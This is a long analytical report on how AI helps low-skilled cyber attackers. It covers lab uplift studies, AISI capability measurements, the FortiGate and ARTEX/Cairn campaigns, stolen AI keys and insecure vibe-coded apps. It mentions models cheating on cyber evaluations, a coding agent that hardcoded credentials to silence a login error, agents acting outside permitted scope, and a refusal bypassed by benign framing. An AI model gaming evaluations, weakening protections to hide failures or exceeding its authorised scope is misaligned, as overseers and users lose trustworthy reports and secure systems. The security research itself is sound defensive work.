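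Participants with AI produced more valid findings and reached more machines, and more of them got into the internal network. But the highest individual score went to someone working without AI.

Yu and colleagues also had the agent attack the network alone, using the same model and the same amount of time, and it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. People using the agent got further than it did alone, the reverse of the result in Tang and colleagues' competition. The difference may lie in the task, since attackers on a real network aren't told where to look for weaknesses, or in the model, since Yu and colleagues used a lightweight one. They appear to have made only one autonomous run, so chance could also explain the agent's failure.

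AI also sharply increased the testers' out-of-scope actions, which Yu and colleagues measured by giving everyone a list of permitted targets and counting each action against anything else. The model could treat a target as forbidden early on and as permitted later. A criminal has no authorised scope, but a novice directing an agent they don't understand might well damage systems they never meant to touch.

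Participants who used the same model tended to take similar attack paths. This is some evidence that beginners using the same tool would leave similar traces for defenders to find.

The study provides little direct evidence about novices, since its participants had penetration-testing experience. It does suggest that AI can also help people who already have relevant skills. If AI helps both novices and skilled attackers, both groups could carry out more attacks.

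### Two small studies of beginners

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a study of a single novice over almost a year. She was a computer science undergraduate who had never tried a hacking competition, and she co-wrote the paper. Using an open-source agent framework called Cybersecurity AI, she practised on beginner challenges and then attempted five from Austria's national competition. Twenty-nine people who had tried the original challenges supplied comparison figures through a survey.

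She found that the agent gave her an overview and a structure to follow, which made starting less overwhelming. She also tried many strategies and spent little time on each. Her experience resembles RAND's onboarding uplift.

The study is very weak as a measurement. It had only one participant, so Schachner and Wachter sensibly declined to run significance tests. She had roughly six years' experience of operating computer systems, so she was a novice at hacking but not at using computers. The comparison group reported its own solving times from memory, and her co-author, who analysed her written reflections, already knew the tool and its developers. The study is valuable for its detailed account of how somebody learns, including her growing concern about how far to trust the tool and depend on it.

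The effect was much larger for phishing. In *Jailbreaking Generative AI*, Mishra and Varshney (2025) gave 30 people phishing tasks in a laboratory and compared those using a generative model with those using ordinary internet resources. The group using the model had a 400% higher task completion rate and took 57% less time.

A 400% rise means the completion rate with AI was five times the rate without it. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the rate without AI was at most 20%. If the rates were 100% and 20%, and the participants were split evenly, 15 of 15 people succeeded with AI and 3 of 15 without it. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even in groups this small. The uplift would be 80 percentage points, which is a better figure than 400% to compare with RAND's 18 points.

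Chatbots may be unusually well suited to phishing because writing a plausible message and copying a login page mostly require text and simple code. Novices don't face the kind of obscure error message that stops them partway through breaking into a network. ChatGPT-4o-Mini refused a plain request for a phishing email, but Mishra and Varshney got past the refusal by presenting the work as benign.

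A novice who finishes the tasks may still be unable to defraud anyone. To check whether the material worked, Mishra and Varshney sent AI-written phishing emails to 12 members of a security research laboratory, who should be better than most people at spotting them. Three entered their passwords, a success rate of 25% with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 57%. All 12 emails reached the inbox under laboratory conditions, but a novice sending them to strangers would first have to get past a spam filter. In a separate survey of 90 people, perceived phishing competence rose by 240% with AI, but this measures confidence more than ability.

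### How long a task models can complete alone

As agents take over more of the work, success depends less on the novice's ability and more on the model's. AISI tracks the model's ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need, and the model itself may take far less time, or more.

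AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks, at a 50% success rate, rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It gave roughly eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026, AISI had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, this time using an 80% success rate. The revision raises the implied annual growth in the horizon from about 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold.

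These figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. By then, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already exceeded the faster trend. If any single earlier model is left out, the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder reports a similar result from Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

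The measurements are rough, because human experts were timed on just over a third of AISI's tasks and the times for the rest are estimates. They are also almost no use for the latest models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the results cannot show how much harder a task it could solve.

To keep models comparable over time, AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the models can do. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its token limit was raised from two million to ten million. Cheating could also make models look more capable than they are. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

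Most of the tasks used to measure the horizons are short and self-contained. To test whether models can carry out whole intrusions, AISI builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In its May results, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Each attempt started with a foothold already inside a weakly protected network.

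AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

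AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer should not get the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. RAND identified the same lack of defenders in its own retest in June.

Results obtained with safeguards switched off can still apply to real attacks, because people who run an open-weight model can remove its safeguards themselves. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, open-weight models with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability would arrive between about March and June 2027.

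## How low-skilled attackers use AI in practice

In the experiments, people and agents mostly attacked prepared targets that nobody was defending. Real attackers choose their own targets, some of them well protected, and investigators usually see only fragments of what they did. In early 2026, however, one attacker left the plans, tools and victim data from a whole campaign on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon's security researchers found them.

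### The FortiGate campaign

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes what the files contained. Between January 11 and February 18, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and a FortiGate can also let staff connect to that network remotely.

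The firewalls' owners had left the administrators' login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code from a phone, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in the firewalls' software. The attacker's scripts searched for these pages and tried commonly reused passwords. A firewall's settings include recoverable staff passwords and the layout of the network behind it, so guessing one password could help the attacker reach other systems on that network.

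In several organisations, the attacker then took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system many companies use to manage accounts, and copied the complete database of credentials. The attacker next targeted backup servers. Criminals who lock files for ransom often disable the backups first, and AWS thinks this attacker may have been preparing to do that.

AWS describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money and with no known state backing. It rates their own skill as low to medium. They could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but they relied on at least two commercial AI services throughout.

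| Stage | What AI supplied | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and entering firewalls | Scripts for scanning at scale and automating connections | Little, since weak passwords were enough |
| Reading the stolen settings | Scripts that decrypted and sorted passwords and network details | Nothing that AWS mentions |
| Mapping the internal network | A custom scanning tool, in versions for two programming languages | The tool failed on unusual cases |
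| Planning the next steps | Step-by-step instructions with time estimates and expected success rates | The attacker struggled when conditions differed from the plan |
| Reaching better-protected systems | Further plans, in one case after the attacker uploaded a victim's full network layout and working passwords | Software was patched, ports were closed, or the flaw did not apply to that version |

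The AI services produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't debug a failed attack or improvise another. In notes on one victim, the attacker described its key systems as "well-protected". When the attacker met serious defences, they generally moved on to an easier target.

AWS believes a campaign of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This is more convincing for the work after the break-ins, when the attacker had to make sense of many unfamiliar networks and write tools to process what they had stolen, than for the break-ins themselves. Criminals were automatically scanning for weak passwords long before generative AI. AWS had no comparison with the same attacker working without AI, so how much AI helped is a matter of judgement.

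The total of 600 devices also overstates the number of victims, because some organisations owned several of them. Nor does it provide a real success rate to replace the invented 1% in the earlier estimate of expected harm, because AWS doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried. The rate would be 1% if the attacker tried 60,000 firewalls, but 0.01% if the attacker tried 6 million.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

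AWS saw nearly everything one attacker did, while an AI company sees the requests of many attackers but often little of what happens afterwards. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

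Most of these people used Claude for preparation. About 67% used it to work on malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to others inside a network. The FortiGate attacker used AI well into that later stage, which is unusual by this measure. But Anthropic's records don't cover what the other 778 did without Claude, and some of them may have moved through networks with ordinary hacking tools.

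The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. They added the scores instead of multiplying them so that an account could still score highly with one element missing. For example, an inexperienced user with no malicious intent might accidentally produce an attack program that spreads by itself. Multiplying would give that account a zero, but Anthropic would still want to know about it. As a result, a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded, or that anyone attempted one.

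The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If the accounts were split about evenly between the halves, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 16 to 29 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection might explain the increase. The models also improved during the year, and because the score includes the model's contribution, the same people making the same requests might have scored higher by the end.

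What people asked for also changed somewhat. Finding accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2%, while building attack tools became 12% less common. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skilled people were using models during live intrusions. This is better evidence of a real shift than the scores are, although it could partly reflect what Anthropic had learned to look for.

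Technical skill was only weakly linked to risk. After removing skill from the risk score, the researchers found that skill correlated with the remaining parts at only r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

This result has several limitations. If Anthropic tends to notice accounts that look either skilled or dangerous, the data would leave out unskilled people doing nothing very dangerous, which would make the link between skill and danger look weaker than it is. Anthropic also inferred people's skill from their activity, which is harder to do when the model does much of the work. Because the score doesn't measure success, the correlation can't show whether skilled attackers succeed more often. All the data come from one company's customers, and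 no outsider has the identities or full requests needed to check the ratings.

### Anthropic's cases

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and extort the owners. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code searched for targets, collected credentials and broke into networks, which Anthropic called "vibe hacking". Anthropic described the operation as sophisticated, so it isn't clear evidence of what a beginner can do. That month, Anthropic also described someone closer to a beginner, who had only basic skills and sold ransomware made with Claude.

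Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. The company chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they are weak evidence about typical misuse.

| Attacker | What is known about their skill | Recorded reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French-speaking political hacktivist | Worked alone and built custom tools with Claude | Internal access at 14 or more of 42 targets |
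| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | Several separate operators with uneven discipline | Data from roughly 200 customers of one software provider, among other victims |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Included two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Russian-speaking espionage group, consistent with the state-linked Midnight Blizzard | Maintained its own family of malware and phishing tools | More than 20 organisations targeted |

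The hacktivist is the strongest case for large uplift. They used Claude to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software, and it worked against at least four sites. They stole political party records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. They also built a search engine that let anyone look up, by name, people linked to the targeted movement. It held tens of millions of rows of data, including national health identifiers. Anthropic describes AI as turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced threats, but it doesn't establish what this one could have done unaided. The hacktivist set up a group of agents and had different models check one another's findings, so they probably knew a fair amount about software.

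The ShinyHunters cases show that an experienced criminal can still be a novice on a particular victim's network, and that AI helps with this too. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic found that people working this way often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They told the agent what they wanted and left it to work out how each company stored its data.

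### How ARTEX and Cairn work

At first, attackers who wanted an agent to run a whole intrusion had to adapt a general coding agent or build something themselves. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found several criminal operations that had relied on the commercial version of Claude Code for weeks. Attack frameworks, which are software that directs one or more agents through the steps of an intrusion, save attackers much of the work of adapting or building a tool. Some capable frameworks were free in 2026.

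ARTEX and Cairn are open-source tools for penetration testing. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) explains how they work. The user names a target and an objective, such as getting into a company's network. AI agents then draw up a plan, look for weaknesses and use existing hacking tools to test possible ways in. They share what they find, so a password that one agent discovers can become another agent's starting point. If an attempt fails, the agents change the plan and try again, day and night, without waiting for the user.

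ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to a commercial service or an open-weight model. According to the FBI's November 13 advisory, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models. These were capable and cheap, and showed no visible resistance to requests framed as penetration testing. Yu and colleagues had picked a model from the same family for their experiment, partly because of this lack of resistance.

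The developer, using the name Autumn-27, published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and said it was for authorised testing. After reports of abuse, the developer made it unavailable on October 8, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition were already circulating. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal.

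That count is a rough estimate of the number of users. The researchers counted internet addresses, and one installation can change its address or have several. Some panels may belong to legitimate testers or to curious people who never attacked anyone. But the count also leaves out careful attackers, who wouldn't leave the control panel open to the internet.

### The autumn 2026 attacks

The FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August 2026. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. Financially motivated attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another case, attackers compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software, and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' environments.

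Security companies reported similar attacks. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, described Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn. They ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and obtained access or data at 10 of them, according to Zorz (2026) in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*. Sabin reports that CrowdStrike saw one group use ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days, though not necessarily all of them were breached. Google linked Cairn to an intrusion in the US aerospace sector and called the moment "a critical inflection point" (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*).

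CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers had earlier found a criminal who used a group of AI agents to build and launch a mass credential theft operation in under six hours. Writing and arranging the tools had been a large part of the FortiGate attacker's work.

US agencies confirmed that attackers had used such frameworks against American targets. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the government's cybersecurity agency dated November 30, mentions "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*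 (2026) called ARTEX one example of a broader move towards largely automated attacks. (The FBI says "super intelligence" where most people would say AI, because of an executive order.)

These reports are less independent than their number suggests. The FBI's advisory draws on security companies' research, and the companies describe some of the same campaigns. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, but their employer, Wiz, belongs to Google and had worked with Google's researchers on this subject. Security companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe. But the FBI and CISA have responded to incidents themselves, and victims such as the hosting platform Railway have reported attacks involving ARTEX.

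AI was not behind everything that went wrong that autumn. Sabin lists outages at Microsoft, United Airlines and the National Security Agency, among others, that had no clear evidence of AI-assisted hacking. An unknown group also infected about 178 major websites in less than a day through a shared web tool, apparently without using AI.

The published success rates are not directly comparable with the invented 1%, because they are per organisation and agents may make thousands of attempts on each one. The Cairn users got something from 10 of at least 19 organisations (at most 53%), and the hacktivist Anthropic described got inside a third of 42 targets. Companies are also more likely to investigate and publicise campaigns that worked, so an attacker who ran ARTEX for a weekend and got nowhere probably appears in no report.

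### Stealing AI access to pay for more attacks

Agents that run around the clock use a lot of computing power. RAND's agent solved its exercises for under $20, but an attacker targeting hundreds of organisations pays much more. Attackers who use a commercial AI account in their own name also create activity that can be traced to them. Many avoid both problems by stealing other people's access.

The usual target is an API key, a secret string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the paying customer. Developers sometimes accidentally leave these keys in public code, mobile apps or websites. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key, and can also use it to run attacks that are billed to the owner and look like the owner's activity. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in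 with the owners' normal use.

Amazon found attackers using ARTEX in what Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, quotes it as calling "a self-sustaining operation". Agents searched for AI keys, and the stolen keys paid for the models that did the searching. Whether such an operation can sustain itself depends on a simple ratio:

keys found per stolen key = value of model use before the owner cancels the key ÷ cost of model use to find one key

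If a stolen key provides $300 of model use and finding another costs $50 (both invented figures), each key can pay for finding six more. The attacker could use five-sixths of the stolen computing power for other attacks and still replace every key that an owner cancels. If a key provides less model use than the next one costs to find, the attacker has to add money to keep the operation going. Finding keys also becomes more expensive as the easiest ones run out.

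Other thieves target people looking for cheap access to AI. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cut-price access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group then sold to other resellers. Even customers with no special access or technical role could be victims.

Criminals have begun to attack AI companies for the same reason. One Russian-speaking actor, previously interested in hotel booking and financial technology platforms, got an AI vendor's automated testing system to reveal its keys for several providers. The actor then used much the same method against about 30 AI companies in four days. The stated aim was to access an unreleased Claude model, and according to Anthropic, every attempt failed.

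Attackers' demand for AI appears to be growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. DeepSeek's models are cheap and readily comply with requests, but some attackers will presumably pay for stronger models, and a stolen account helps hide the attacker's identity in a way that a cheap account doesn't.

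### Phishing and impersonation

In the laboratory, AI helped novices most with phishing, but phishing is a fairly ordinary use of AI among the people Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues found targeted phishing about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts, and phishing in general became 8.6% less common from the first half of the year to the second. AI-written phishing may not have fallen overall, because a company can easily miss requests for phishing messages and many other models can fulfil them.

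State-backed attackers also use AI for phishing. The Russian-speaking group in the table had AI agents research and register web addresses, set up the servers, send the emails and watch for victims who fell for them. A person intervened mainly to adjust the instructions. A low-skilled criminal could get the wording of the emails from a chatbot, but the FortiGate attacker's difficulties suggest that keeping such an operation running would be harder.

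Cryptocurrency exchanges have to check who their customers are, and some ask for live video of the person's face. Greig reports that in a recent impersonation case, Amazon found attackers feeding real-time deepfakes into these checks, so the exchange received a generated face instead of the camera's picture. Some of the people who tried to fool ID.me in 2020 also used deepfakes.

Criminals can get past an identity check without a deepfake. The actor who later attacked AI companies also ran fake verification pages that relayed victims' submissions to the real service. The victims completed a genuine check of their own identity, and the actor then took over the verified session and kept the documents.

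### Does skill still matter?

In a section of its September report headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", Anthropic argues that state-backed groups and lone individuals now have access to the same capabilities and differ chiefly in intent. The FortiGate and hacktivist cases are good evidence that people with modest skills can now do things that used to take a team, but the stronger claim that skill no longer makes much difference to the result doesn't fit the evidence.

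AWS recorded an attacker who got past weak passwords but failed against patched systems, despite having access to the same AI services throughout. Someone more skilled might have found another way into the patched systems. Access to AI also didn't prevent the attacker from carelessly leaving victims' data unencrypted on an open server.

This evidence is getting old, though. The FortiGate campaign ended about five months before ARTEX appeared. The attacker's main weakness was an inability to adapt when a plan failed, and attack frameworks assign that task to agents. RAND's retest with an agent, which came between those two events, suggests that being unable to read an error message now matters much less. A similar attacker would probably get further today.

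They would still meet some of the same obstacles. According to the FBI, security software on the machines blocked several methods ARTEX used to try to reach the servers that control a network's accounts. ARTEX also produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which can set off alarms. That may not matter to a thief who can steal a database within three hours, but it matters to a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year. However, agents can find ways round partial defences. In one case listed by the FBI, they made a list of the Windows machines that lacked a particular security product.

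The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets. This describes what the tool makes possible, but many of its known users don't fit that description. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed actors, and McCarthy and Ramati describe attempts by the Chinese state-aligned group Storm-0940 to use ARTEX against software suppliers. The attackers behind the South Korean thefts wanted money, but we can't infer their level of training from that. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI named no individuals or groups in its December notice. The autumn attacks therefore show that the frameworks work on real networks, but they are weak evidence about who can operate them successfully.

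State-backed and professional groups also get more out of the same models. The Russian-speaking group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The Chinese-speaking group had Claude examine the software of network appliances and found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, then tried its working attacks on copies of the products in its own laboratory. These groups knew what was worth automating and how to test the results, whereas the FortiGate attacker had a plan for nearly everything but often couldn't tell why an attempt had failed.

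Attackers' own records may eventually settle more of this, because they can show what the person contributed and what came from the model. That can't be learned from victims or success rates. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompt logs that coding agents left on attackers' machines. Some people used AI to write malicious code, which was sometimes very sophisticated, others used it to expand criminal campaigns, and many used it to look for software flaws. These logs are biased, though, because they come from attackers who made mistakes, as did the FortiGate files. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also exposed their own server and several access tokens. Careless people are easier to catch, so investigators may be overestimating how many of the attackers using AI are unskilled.

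The frameworks have mainly increased how much one attacker can attempt. CISA found that they let attackers try more organisations and more routes into each, but don't change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they look for. More attempts may be enough for a low-skilled criminal with no particular victim in mind, who can skip the well-defended companies, as the FortiGate attacker did, and still find hundreds of others with a weak password. A state-backed group that wants the plans for one drone can't choose its target so freely, and still needs skill when the first few attempts fail.

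## Insecure software built by people who are not programmers

People who build apps without knowing how to program create more poorly defended targets for low-skilled attackers who give up on well-defended ones. They leave the code to an AI agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Lovable, a popular app builder, reported more than 8 million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026).

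### From a request to a web address

Suppose the clinic owner from the earlier example asks an app builder for a page where patients can book appointments and check their own details. The builder's agent picks a design, typically a page that runs in the visitor's browser and a database on a server. It writes the code and shows the owner a preview. The owner changes the colours, makes a test booking and clicks "publish". The builder then puts the app at an address on its own domain, where patients can use it.

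A programmer would have had to decide who may log in, who may read which records, and where to keep passwords and keys. The owner mentioned none of this, so the agent made those decisions by default in the code it wrote.

Deng and colleagues give examples from apps that were live on the internet. In one, the login code looked up the customer's email address and let the person in, with a note to add a password check later. Nobody added it, so anyone who knew a customer's email address could get into the account. In another, the agent followed the project's instructions to disguise a secret OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a place or two, and store it in the code. Anyone who read the code could have reversed the shift.

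Both apps would have seemed fine to their makers, because people who test their own app check that they can get in but rarely check whether strangers can too.

### A customer table that any visitor can query

The clinic's database might contain this table:

| Account | Name | Phone | Reason for visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ana | Ana | 555-0101 | Back pain |
| ben | Ben | 555-0102 | Vaccination |
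| chloe | Chloe | 555-0103 | Pregnancy test |

When Ana opens the page, code in her browser requests the row that belongs to "ana" from the database. But Ana controls her browser, so she can change the request to get someone else's row. The server has to restrict which rows she can get, for example with a row-level security rule in the database that returns a row only if its account matches the person logged in.

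| Request | Result without the rule | Result with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana logs in and asks for her own row | Ana's row | Ana's row |
| Ana logs in and asks for every row | All three rows | Ana's row |
| A stranger asks for every row without logging in | All three rows | Nothing |

The owner tests only the first request, which gives the same result with or without the rule, so they don't notice that the rule is missing. Changing records also needs a rule, or a stranger could cancel Ben's appointment.

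Many of these apps use Supabase, a hosted database service. Each page's code includes a key that identifies the app's project to Supabase, and the key is visible to any visitor by design. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that exposing the key is safe when row-level rules are in place, but without them the key gives anyone access to the entire database.

### The Lovable and Moltbook exposures

In March 2025, Matt Palmer and a colleague checked 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. A script visited each homepage, recorded the requests the page sent to outside services, and tried requesting all the data instead. This worked on 170 projects, about 10% (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. Because the script checked only homepages and never logged in, it would have missed flaws deeper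 in the apps.

Palmer worked for Replit, one of Lovable's competitors, but an engineer at another company independently found and demonstrated the same problem. Lovable added a security scanner in April. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a project had any row-level rule, so a rule that let everyone read everything would have passed. In May, Palmer found that a site maintained by a Lovable employee restricted only people who had logged in. He added a record marked as paid without paying.

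The official vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It also notes that Lovable disputes the entry, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said he hadn't written a single line of its code. On January 31, 2026, researchers at Wiz found that anyone could read and change its whole database. The exposed data included 1.5 million login tokens, any of which would let a stranger take over an agent's account, along with about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained OpenAI keys, so the flaw also put OpenAI accounts at risk.

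Moltbook's team fixed the vulnerabilities within about three hours of the report, but needed several attempts. The first fix stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive tables but still let them edit posts, which thousands of agents were reading. Someone who doesn't know how the database works would have trouble noticing that a fix is incomplete.

### RedAccess's scan

Some apps have little or no access control. In May 2026, the Israeli security company RedAccess announced that it had found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other web assets made with tools from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. The researchers did no hacking. These four companies host customers' apps on their own domains by default, so the researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms (PPC Land, 2026). They identified about 5,000 apps with almost no access control, and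 roughly 40% of those appeared to expose sensitive data.

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) says that all 5,000 apps contained sensitive corporate data. But RedAccess's own article, which The Hacker News (2026) published as a partner contribution, says that 5,000 "looked corporate" and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. In the more cautious accounts, the 40% is a share of apps that the researchers had already singled out. Two thousand apps are only about 0.5% of the 380,000 assets, many of which their makers presumably meant to be public. However, the search missed apps that people had moved to their own domains.

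RedAccess sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity, and the article ends by offering readers an audit. The article says the exposed apps "often" gave visitors administrator access, but PPC Land reports that the company's chief executive, Dor Zvi, said a small number of apps did.

RedAccess's core finding has some independent support. Axios checked several apps itself, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's full customer service conversations. WIRED saw live apps but couldn't be certain that the data in them was real. RedAccess says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps and that they confirmed their data had been exposed.

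The app-building companies replied that users choose whether an app is public. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said it was "expected behavior" for public apps to be accessible and that users could change the setting with one click. Lovable said it gives people the tools to build securely, but that an app's creator is ultimately responsible for configuring it. Base44's parent company, Wix, attributed the exposures to users' configuration choices and said it had received no verified example. The companies also complained about how RedAccess had notified them. According to Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data*, Masad said Replit had less than 24 hours' notice, while Lovable and Base44 said they had not received the apps' addresses.

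The replies are compatible with what RedAccess found. Its researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting, and people who don't know they need to change it won't do so, even if it takes only one click. Some owners thanked RedAccess for the warning and secured their apps or took them offline, which suggests they had not knowingly published the data.

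A privacy setting would help with an internal dashboard, but it can't protect the clinic's patients, because a booking page has to be public. The clinic needs correct access rules in its database, as Lovable's and Moltbook's users did.

### An audit of 200 live apps

RedAccess looked for apps that lacked access controls. To find subtler flaws, Deng and colleagues took a random sample of 200 live web apps whose code was public and at least 90% AI-written. They had AI agents inspect each app, using four combinations of agent and security instructions. Another agent tested the suspected flaws with harmless probes, and two of the researchers then had to agree that each remaining flaw was exploitable.

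The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the apps, and broken access control in 64%. Palmer's 10% is much lower largely because he checked only homepages, for one kind of mistake. The researchers chose apps by how much of the code AI had written, without knowing who had instructed it, so some of the makers were probably professional programmers.

Of the 1,186 vulnerabilities, 55.5% came from breaking a security rule that nobody had stated, such as the rule that permissions must be checked on the server. Another 8.4% appeared when the agent removed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one case, the login service was failing, so the agent bypassed it with a fixed username and password written into the code, and the maker would have seen only that the error had gone.

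### How often generated code is both working and secure

Benchmarks give agents a fixed set of programming tasks, then run hidden tests to check whether the code does what was requested and whether attacks on it succeed. In 2025, the best model on *BaxBench*, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs 62% of the time. The researchers could break into about half of the correct programs that the models wrote.

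Later benchmarks start from flaws in real software. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses features that human programmers originally implemented insecurely. Endor Labs, which sells code security, runs an extended version of that test, and Haynes (2026) reports the September results in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code around 150 known flaws and had agents rewrite it at three scales, from single functions to much of a project, which made 450 tasks.

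| Test | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Did the request mention security? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | No |
| Haynes | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | Yes, in general terms |
| Haynes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | Yes, in general terms |
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | About 90% | 25.1% | No |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | No |
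| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | Yes, in one sentence |

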